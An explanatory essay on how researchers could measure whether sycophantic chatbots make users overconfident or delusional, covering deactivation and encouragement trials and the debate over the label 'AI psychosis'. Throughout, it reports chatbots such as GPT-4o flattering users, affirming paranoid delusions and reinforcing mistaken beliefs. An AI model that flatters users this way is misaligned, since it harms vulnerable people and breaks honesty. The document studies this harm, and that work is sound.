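The April update reached all ChatGPT users, but people who used the chatbot for hours a day were exposed to it far more. If certainty rose by 3 points among heavy users and by 0.5 among light users, the 2.5-point difference would be evidence of an effect. It would understate the effect on heavy users, because light users were exposed too.

This design assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the update. That is doubtful, since heavy users may already have been growing more certain, either because of the chatbot or because they were absorbed in a new idea. To check, researchers would need ratings from several weeks before the update. They would also have to classify people by their use before 24 April, since a flattering chatbot may encourage longer chats, and excitement about a new theory may also lead someone to chat more.

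### What a few days can show

The updated model was fully available for only about three days before OpenAI began restoring the old one, so someone who used ChatGPT twice a week might have talked to it only once. With daily ratings from enough people, researchers could have detected an immediate jump in certainty like those in the one-session experiments, but not slow entrenchment. If the update raised certainty by 0.2 points a day, the total would be 36 points after six months but only 0.8 points after four days, which is easy to miss.

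The permanent removal of GPT-4o allows a longer follow-up, but it tests whether beliefs weaken once the chatbot is gone, not how they formed. A man who became convinced of a theory over a year of talking with GPT-4o may stay convinced without it, so even if his certainty didn't fall after February 2026, GPT-4o could still have helped raise it.

### Paying people to stop

Researchers can create a sudden change themselves, rather than wait for a company to make another mistake, by paying a randomly chosen half of a group of users to stop using a chatbot. They could follow the design of *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, for which Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who did so became less politically polarised but also knew less about the news. Similarly, people who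 stop using a chatbot might become less sure of their mistaken beliefs but also lose a good source of corrections.

In the summer of 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to AI, randomly assigning 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group saw more people in person. The researchers did not measure beliefs, but they could easily have added a few ratings to the same surveys.

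Their trial also had two problems that a study of beliefs would have to solve. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. Researchers could offer different amounts and check whether the effect is larger among those who demand more. Dropout was also uneven, with 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group not completing the final survey of the study period. The likely reason is that the bonus for complying was $80 in the first group and $5.71 in the second. Paying both groups equally for completing surveys, separately from the payment for abstaining, may not be enough to prevent this.

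Effects may also be small. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025), which reports later and larger experiments, found that six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations compared with one week without it. A simple two-group comparison needs about 4,400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3.

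In a study recruiting at the University of Calgary, participants will have periods of normal, partly blocked and fully blocked chatbot access over about two weeks, and will do thinking tasks in a laboratory. If those tasks include confidence ratings, researchers could learn whether people judge their own answers differently when they can't consult a chatbot.

### Encouraging people to start

Of the people in the 14-day group who finished the trial, 19% had used AI when they were supposed to abstain. An encouragement design allows for such incomplete compliance. Researchers offer a randomly chosen group a reason to use a chatbot, such as a free subscription and weekly reminders, and let everyone decide whether to use one.

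Suppose 50% of people who are encouraged to use a chatbot do so regularly, compared with 30% of people who aren't. Suppose also that average certainty is 1 point higher in the encouraged group. The table shows what this implies for 1,000 encouraged people.

| Type of person | Number | Effect of encouragement on use | Effect on certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot regularly anyway | 300 | None | 0 |
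| Uses one regularly only if encouraged | 200 | Starts regular use | +5 |
| Doesn't use one regularly either way | 500 | None | 0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | +20 percentage points | +1 |

The average rise of 1 point is 1,000 points in total. If encouragement affects certainty only through regular use, the whole rise comes from the 200 people whose use changed, an average of 5 points each (1 ÷ 0.20). *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis* (2025) sets out the general logic. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) applies it to conversations with AI and adds the condition that assignment must push everyone in the same direction. Here, the reminders must not make anyone use the chatbot less.

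The assumption that encouragement affects people only through their use of the chatbot can easily fail. If the reminders praise the chatbot's accuracy, they might make everyone half a point surer of what it has already told them. Only the other half-point would then come from new use, and the true effect would be 2.5 points (0.5 ÷ 0.20) instead of 5. A free subscription might also lead the 300 existing users to chat for longer, and the calculation would wrongly attribute any effect on them to the 200 new users. Reminders should therefore not mention the chatbot's quality, and researchers should record how much people use the chatbot as well as whether they use it.

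Low take-up also makes the estimate imprecise. A margin of error of ±1 point on the average becomes ±5 points on the effect of use. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment that randomised patients' access to a chatbot, only 17.1% of those offered the chatbot used it. The estimated effects on users were about five times the effects of the offer, and the uncertainty grows by about the same factor.

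The 5-point figure applies to people who start using a chatbot because someone encouraged them to. It is weak evidence about devoted users, whose behaviour the encouragement doesn't change. A deactivation study would include more of those users, provided they accept the payment.

### What only companies can do

Outside researchers can't find out exactly who received the April update, at what hour, or what the chatbot then told them, but OpenAI presumably can. It may also know who was in the A/B test and in what order everyone else received the update. If that order was random, people who received it on Thursday could be compared with those who received it on Friday. But OpenAI's records don't include certainty ratings, because nobody collected them at the time.

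Companies can combine their records with surveys. The MIT Media Lab describes a collaboration in which OpenAI used software to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some of the users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a parallel trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. Both projects focused on emotional use and well-being.

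To measure belief distortion, a company could recruit volunteers and, when a new version of its chatbot was ready for release, give it to a random half of them immediately and to the rest three months later. It would not have to make anyone's chatbot worse on purpose. Throughout the trial, all volunteers would rate their certainty about the same personal beliefs, answer questions with known answers, and respond to contrary evidence. If 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had volunteered in 2025, the trial would have had 50,000 participants, enough to detect an average effect of about 0.025 standard deviations and to look for large changes in a small minority.

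Such a trial could show whether one version leaves people more confident, less accurate or harder to correct than another when they choose their own topics. Researchers could attribute the difference to sycophancy only if the versions differed in little else. OpenAI says it often tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it could presumably compare models trained with and without the thumbs-up signal. Outsiders could attempt something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, as *The Lock-in Hypothesis* suggests, but only with people willing to install it. To include a no-chat control, researchers running either kind of trial would also have to pay a third group to stop using the chatbot.

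## The label "AI psychosis" and the precedent of attenuated psychosis syndrome

The best-known name for what such trials look for is "AI psychosis". The idea began as a narrower hypothesis in a 2023 editorial, in which the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. As *The Parallel Consultation* summarises his reasoning, the conversations seem realistic, and few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia. Afterwards chatbot users, and especially their relatives, wrote to him about their experiences. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he then called for clinicians to publish properly documented cases.

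In July and August 2025, *Psychology Today*, *Time*, the BBC and the *Washington Post* ran articles on "AI psychosis", and the term soon covered much more than Østergaard's hypothesis. The best-known cases that Nielsen and Osler list under it include a man whose paranoid delusions ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed, but also two teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots.

Academics use the term almost as loosely. One review counted nine synonyms and found no operational case definition, that is, no rule precise enough for two clinicians to count the same people. Yeung and colleagues (2025), quoted by Nielsen and Osler, define AI psychosis as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged interaction with AI. This definition doesn't require a delusion. UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* describes a patient with health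 anxiety who puts the same worry to ChatGPT 20 times a day and receives the same sensible reassurance each time. If her anxiety got worse, she would have AI psychosis by this definition, though she has not lost touch with reality.

Some authors count both symptoms and sources loosely. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert's letter and a literature review as separate entries in a table of numbered cases, although neither is a patient.

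### What a definition does to a count

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander estimated how common AI psychosis is by surveying readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports 4,156 responses from people who did not know the topic in advance. Alexander asked whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and assumed that each respondent was close to about 150 people. Respondents reported 77 cases among an estimated 623,400 people, or about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

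Alexander then sorted 60 of the descriptions by the person's history and condition. The table applies his categories to all 77 cases, and each row adds a requirement to the one above.

| Who counts as a case | Descriptions | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the 60 | 60 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Had no earlier psychotic illness | 41 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Had no other known risk factor either | 22 | 1 in 22,000 |
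| Became fully psychotic | 6 | 1 in 81,000 |

Alexander rounds the last figure to 1 in 100,000. The survey's rates therefore differ tenfold depending on the definition. The strictest rate is based on only six people, and their friends, not doctors, described them.

To check his method, Alexander asked respondents how many people close to them were identical twins or were named Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates. This suggests that respondents can count the people close to them, but it doesn't show that they know what those people believe, because beliefs are much easier to hide than a first name.

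The last two rows differ by 16 people who had no known risk factors and had become, in Alexander's words, "somewhat crackpottish". They had taken up fringe mathematics or crystals, for instance, but otherwise remained mostly normal. They are the closest match to subclinical belief distortion. The survey must miss most people like them, because it counted them only if a friend noticed the change and thought of it as AI psychosis.

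### Two searches of medical records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, so they searched the centre's records. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises the resulting paper, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. The paper covers 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026.

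The researchers searched the notes for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the preprint of the study, reports that 73 patients remained:

- 28 whom the raters judged to have AI psychosis
- 17 who used AI without apparent harm
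- 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot

The 28 cases of AI psychosis are 0.013% of all the patients, or about 1 in 7,700. The similarity to Alexander's loose estimate is a coincidence, because his figure is a yearly rate among people's acquaintances, while Vanderbilt's is a total over more than three years among people in mental health care, most of whom presumably never had psychosis. If 5% of the patients had psychosis, for example, the rate among those patients would be about 1 in 385.

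Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis. The headline in Psychiatric News goes further than this figure allows, because 61% is the share of cases who were in a first episode, not the share of first-episode patients who became cases. Still, only 3 of the 17 unharmed users and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI were in a first episode, so the difference needs explaining. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) raises the possibility that new patients have longer interviews, which makes doctors more likely to record chatbot use. But longer interviews should also have turned up more harmless use among new patients. A bias in judgement could explain the pattern better, because doctors and relatives look for a recent cause when someone first falls ill but see no need to explain a tenth relapse.

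The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, so a constant rate would have produced about 16 cases. The excess fits their suspicion that GPT-4o's sycophancy played a part, but far more people were using chatbots by then, and more doctors had heard of AI psychosis.

Østergaard's group had done a similar search in Denmark. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, they had records for nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed the mental health of 38 of them, or about 1 in 1,400. This rate is more than five times Vanderbilt's, but the Danish researchers counted any harm, including suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as well as delusions. The Danish patients may also have been more seriously ill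 already.

Both searches could find a case only if a doctor asked about chatbots or a patient mentioned them, and someone wrote it down. Østergaard tells Healthcare in Europe that his study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". If Vanderbilt's doctors recorded one relevant case in ten, the true number would be 280. Nobody knows the real fraction, so the searches give a minimum number of suspected cases, and the raters may have wrongly blamed the chatbot for some of them.

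Doctors elsewhere have formed different impressions. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a surge in patients after reading the news, but Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that it did not happen.

The larger problem for research on milder distortion is that neither study includes people outside psychiatric care. Clinical notes also seldom record how sure someone is of an ordinary belief, and even complete records would not show how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot.

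### An earlier attempt to diagnose mild symptoms

Psychiatrists have already argued about whether to give a diagnosis to people whose symptoms fall short of psychosis. While preparing the DSM-5, its working group on psychotic disorders proposed a "psychosis risk syndrome", later renamed attenuated psychosis syndrome. To qualify, a person had to have mild delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech but still have a fairly intact grasp of reality. The symptoms had to occur at least weekly, have begun or worsened within the past year, and cause enough distress or disability to need care.

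Supporters argued that these people were already ill and asking for help, and that without a diagnosis they might get no treatment or the wrong one. They also argued that the months before a first episode might be the best time to prevent it. Critics, including Allen Frances, who had led work on the previous edition, replied that most of these people would never become psychotic. They feared that doctors would stigmatise teenagers and prescribe them antipsychotic drugs for an illness they would not develop.

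The DSM-5's field trials included too few patients with attenuated psychosis syndrome to show whether ordinary clinicians could diagnose it consistently. The manual, published in 2013, therefore listed the syndrome among conditions needing further study. It also mentions the syndrome as an example under a residual category of psychotic disorders, so doctors can still record it.

Later research supported the critics on the risk of psychosis. In a small Australian study from 2003, Yung and colleagues found that 41% of high-risk patients became psychotic within a year. Fusar-Poli and colleagues combined the available studies in 2012 and estimated the risk at 22% after one year and 29% after two. In 2021, with many more patients, Salazar de Pablo and colleagues estimated 15% after one year and 19% after two, which means about four in five had not developed psychosis by then. The estimates may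 have fallen because clinics began to see people earlier and treat them better, or because they accepted people who were never at much risk.

The evidence on stigma is more mixed. Yang and colleagues (2015) found that young people at high risk of psychosis felt more stigma over their symptoms than over being told they were at risk, though they felt some over the label too. But everyone in the study had already come to a clinic, so it would have missed people who stayed away because they feared the label.

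Drug treatment has clearer harms. In a 2006 trial by McGlashan and colleagues, high-risk patients taking the antipsychotic olanzapine gained almost 9 kg in a year, compared with 0.3 kg on placebo. Fewer of them became psychotic, but with only 60 patients in the trial, the difference could have been due to chance. Under current British guidelines, doctors should not use antipsychotics to prevent psychosis in people at risk. Even so, Raballo and colleagues found in a 2020 meta-analysis that roughly a quarter of patients in high-risk studies were already taking antipsychotics when they enrolled.

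The proposed attenuated psychosis syndrome had written criteria, structured interviews and two decades of follow-up studies, but "AI psychosis" has none of these. Applying the syndrome's criteria to "AI psychosis" would not solve the problem, because they require distress or disability, and a firmly held belief that someone finds pleasant may cause neither.

### Why most alarms would be false

Mild psychosis is hard to diagnose partly because of arithmetic. The table shows the results of giving 10,000 people a hypothetical test that flags 80% of those who have a condition (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity).

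| Share who have the condition | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of those flagged who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 1,400 | 63% |

At 1% prevalence, false alarms outnumber real cases by about 25 to 1 because almost everyone screened is healthy. The PQ-B cutoff that flagged 28% of young American adults has this problem. Raising specificity to 99% would reduce false alarms to 99 per 10,000 people screened and raise the share of flagged people who are real cases to 45%.

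How often a positive result on the interviews used in specialist clinics is correct depends on how common later psychosis is among the people tested. In 2015 Fusar-Poli and colleagues found that these interviews identified 96% of the people who later became psychotic but correctly ruled out only 47% of those who did not. Among people referred to such clinics, about a quarter of those who tested positive later developed psychosis. If the interviews were equally accurate in a wider population where 1% of people were going to develop psychosis, fewer than 2% of the positive results would be correct.

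A positive result on the test in the table would be far less reliable for AI psychosis. At Alexander's loose rate of 1 in 10,000, the test would flag about 200,000 people in every million, and 80 of them, or 1 in 2,500, would be real cases.

A low hit rate can be acceptable if a false alarm does little harm. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) describes software that identifies patients at high risk of a suicide attempt. In earlier testing, 1 in 23 of the people it flagged (also about 4%) later reported suicidal thoughts, and the centre considers this effective. The software is meant to help doctors decide whom to assess further. A false alarm therefore usually leads to an unnecessary conversation, whereas a mistaken diagnosis of psychosis can stay in someone's records for life.

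Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), are developing a questionnaire for problematic chatbot use. It covers whether people prefer the chatbot to their friends and whether they believe it over human experts. Karthik Sarma, the psychiatrist who founded the group, says that the concern is the combination of answers, and that no single answer is necessarily a problem. The same arithmetic applies to combinations of answers, so the questionnaire would be safer to use as a reason to talk to someone than as grounds for a diagnosis.

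A randomised trial largely avoids the problem, because it compares the averages of two groups and nobody has to decide which participants are ill.

### The case against the label

Nielsen and Osler object mainly that "AI psychosis" groups together conditions that need different treatment. They borrow a distinction from Jaspers between the content of an experience and its form. Imagining, remembering and hallucinating a white mouse are different experiences with the same content. Likewise, people with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that the neighbours are spying on them. A doctor who grouped them by that belief would learn little about how to help them. Nielsen and Osler think that grouping patients because their delusions involve AI is the same mistake.

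They also doubt that the phenomenon is new. In 1810 a London patient, James Tilly Matthews, believed that a machine called an air loom was influencing him, and in the early 2000s psychiatrists debated whether the experience of being a webcam was a new form of psychosis. This is a good argument against a new diagnosis based on the content of delusions. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use may well fit this old pattern of delusions about technology. But a chatbot, unlike the air loom, answers the user. Augustin and colleagues see this as the important difference, because the chatbot may help to build the delusion. Nielsen and Osler partly agree, and suggest that the relationship between user and chatbot may be the new part.

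Another problem with "AI-induced psychosis" is that it names a cause. Nielsen and Osler compare it to speaking of "job loss psychosis". A lost job may contribute to a breakdown, but psychiatrists would also ask about the person's history and vulnerability. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, show how hard it is to use the term consistently. They prefer it for its "greater etiological precision" (precision about causes), but then explain that they do not mean "induced" causally. They also accept that it covers at least four situations, including an overvalued idea that a sycophantic chatbot has reinforced in someone who is not psychotic.

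Finally, the label may stigmatise ordinary users. People grow fond of chatbots and sometimes believe their mistakes, which is unsurprising when companies design them to be likeable and trustworthy. If these people expect others to call them psychotic, they may hide what is happening from friends who could help.

### Existential drift

Nielsen and Osler's alternative, existential drift, is a gradual change in what a person experiences as real and ordinary. They start from the philosopher Edmund Husserl's idea of the lifeworld, the familiar world that people take for granted before they form any particular belief about it. We experience this world as objective partly because other people share it, see it from their own positions, and sometimes correct us.

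A chatbot has no point of view of its own, but its replies can feel like those of someone who has one. It appears to share the user's situation and confirms their view of things. Most users also hear from many other people, but for someone with few other contacts, the chatbot may come to shape what seems normal, until they feel that others share their private view of the world.

Nielsen and Osler suggest this could happen in two ways. Some people would feel the tension between the world they share with the chatbot and the one around them. Others would notice nothing, because the chatbot's apparent understanding would hide how isolated they had become. These people could sincerely tell a researcher that nothing had changed.

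The process need not be an illness. Nielsen and Osler compare it to joining a cult or an echo chamber, except that there is no real community. In their view, it becomes psychosis when the person can no longer see their own perspective as others would.

Nielsen and Osler call the account speculative, but this boundary suggests a possible measure. Researchers could ask users how a sceptical friend would see their idea, then have the friend judge the answer. This is similar to testing whether people in a quarrel can state the other side's case. A user who did steadily worse over several months would be losing the ability that Nielsen and Osler consider decisive. However, the test would cover only one idea at a time.

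### The case for keeping it

Nielsen and Osler concede that a provocative name is politically useful because it draws attention to harm and to the companies whose design choices may contribute to it, while few rules apply to those companies. Nielsen and Osler are not sure how much this attention achieves. Public criticism seems to have led OpenAI to make GPT-5 less agreeable, but users complained that it was cold, and within weeks the company made it friendlier again.

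A familiar name may also help people get treatment sooner. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. She wants psychiatrists to ask patients regularly how they use AI. Doctors who have heard of AI psychosis are more likely to ask, and relatives are more likely to recognise a problem. This would also make medical records more complete, although recorded cases would then rise even if the illness became no more common.

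These are reasons for journalists and campaigners to use a memorable phrase, but they don't help a researcher decide whom to count. Early treatment also benefits only people who have a condition it can help, which excludes someone who is just too sure of a business plan and needs frank financial advice.

### Other names, and four roles for the chatbot

Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis", a term that leaves open whether the chatbot caused the psychosis. He has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and heavy chatbot use may sometimes be a similar sign. Pierre, Gaeta, Sarma and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets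 of AI psychosis*, adds that she had gone without sleep beforehand. Grief, sleeplessness and the chatbot could each have contributed.

Morrin and colleagues use the term "AI-associated delusions", as do Augustin and colleagues. This term is even more precise, because the reported cases mostly involve delusions, while the hallucinations typical of schizophrenia are uncommon. "Associated" is still vague, because it could include the Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but may never have used a chatbot.

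Torous and his co-authors Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux classify cases by the chatbot's role rather than giving them all a single name. The table lists the four roles, the number of Vanderbilt patients in each, and how the same distinctions might apply to ordinary beliefs.

| Role | In psychosis | Vanderbilt patients | In an ordinary belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms | 3 | Gives the user a false idea |
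| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms | 18 | Makes the user surer of a hunch |
| Co-author | Helps to build the delusion | 0 | Adds arguments to the user's theory |
| Object | Is what the delusion is about | 6 | Seems wiser to the user than it is |

The raters could not classify the remaining patient. They classified no chatbot as a co-author, which is surprising because many researchers suspect that chatbots build delusions together with their users. The raters may have missed co-authors because they had only doctors' notes, and telling whether a chatbot added new ideas or merely agreed with old ones requires reading the conversation. Separating a catalyst from an amplifier is also difficult, because it depends on what the patient believed beforehand, which a doctor usually hears about only later. The roles can also overlap. If a man believes that his chatbot is conscious because it keeps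 telling him so, the chatbot is both the object of the belief and an amplifier. Nobody has yet validated the typology clinically.

The roles would be easier to study for milder beliefs, because researchers can record what participants believe before the first chat, keep the transcripts, and ask about each role separately.

### Whether "subclinical" implies a disease

Doctors usually call a condition subclinical when a disease is present but has not yet produced clear symptoms. Pierre and colleagues use the word this way for a psychotic or mood disorder that nobody had detected. Alexander writes of a "subclinical tendency towards crackpottery" that chatbots expose. In both uses, the person already has the problem, and the chatbot reveals or worsens it.

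Excess confidence need not begin that way. The simulated user reasoned perfectly but became overconfident because she trusted a sycophantic chatbot. Calling her belief subclinical suggests that she has a mild form of an illness, when she has none. It also suggests that she would become ill if her confidence kept growing, although evidence from attenuated psychosis syndrome indicates that most people with much stronger warning signs do not develop psychosis within a few years.

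The word "subclinical" is harmless if it means only that someone has no diagnosable symptoms, distress or impairment. Readers may still take it in its medical sense, so it is safer to report what the study measured, such as "Participants who used the chatbot were on average 6 points more overconfident than those who did not." Writing "The chatbot caused subclinical delusions" would imply both that the beliefs were delusional in kind and that they were a step toward disease.

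Ordinary words can also imply judgements. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards "strongly questionable convictions", without specifying who finds them questionable. The article also mentions people who report spiritual awakenings with a chatbot, and notes that psychiatry does not recognise these experiences as illness, though they can be profoundly destabilising. A researcher could report how sure these people have become, how they respond to objections and whether they are still sleeping and working, without deciding whether the awakenings were real.

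Trials would still need clinical terms to specify which symptoms would lead researchers to stop a participant's sessions and refer that person for care. The researchers should write these symptoms down before the first chat.
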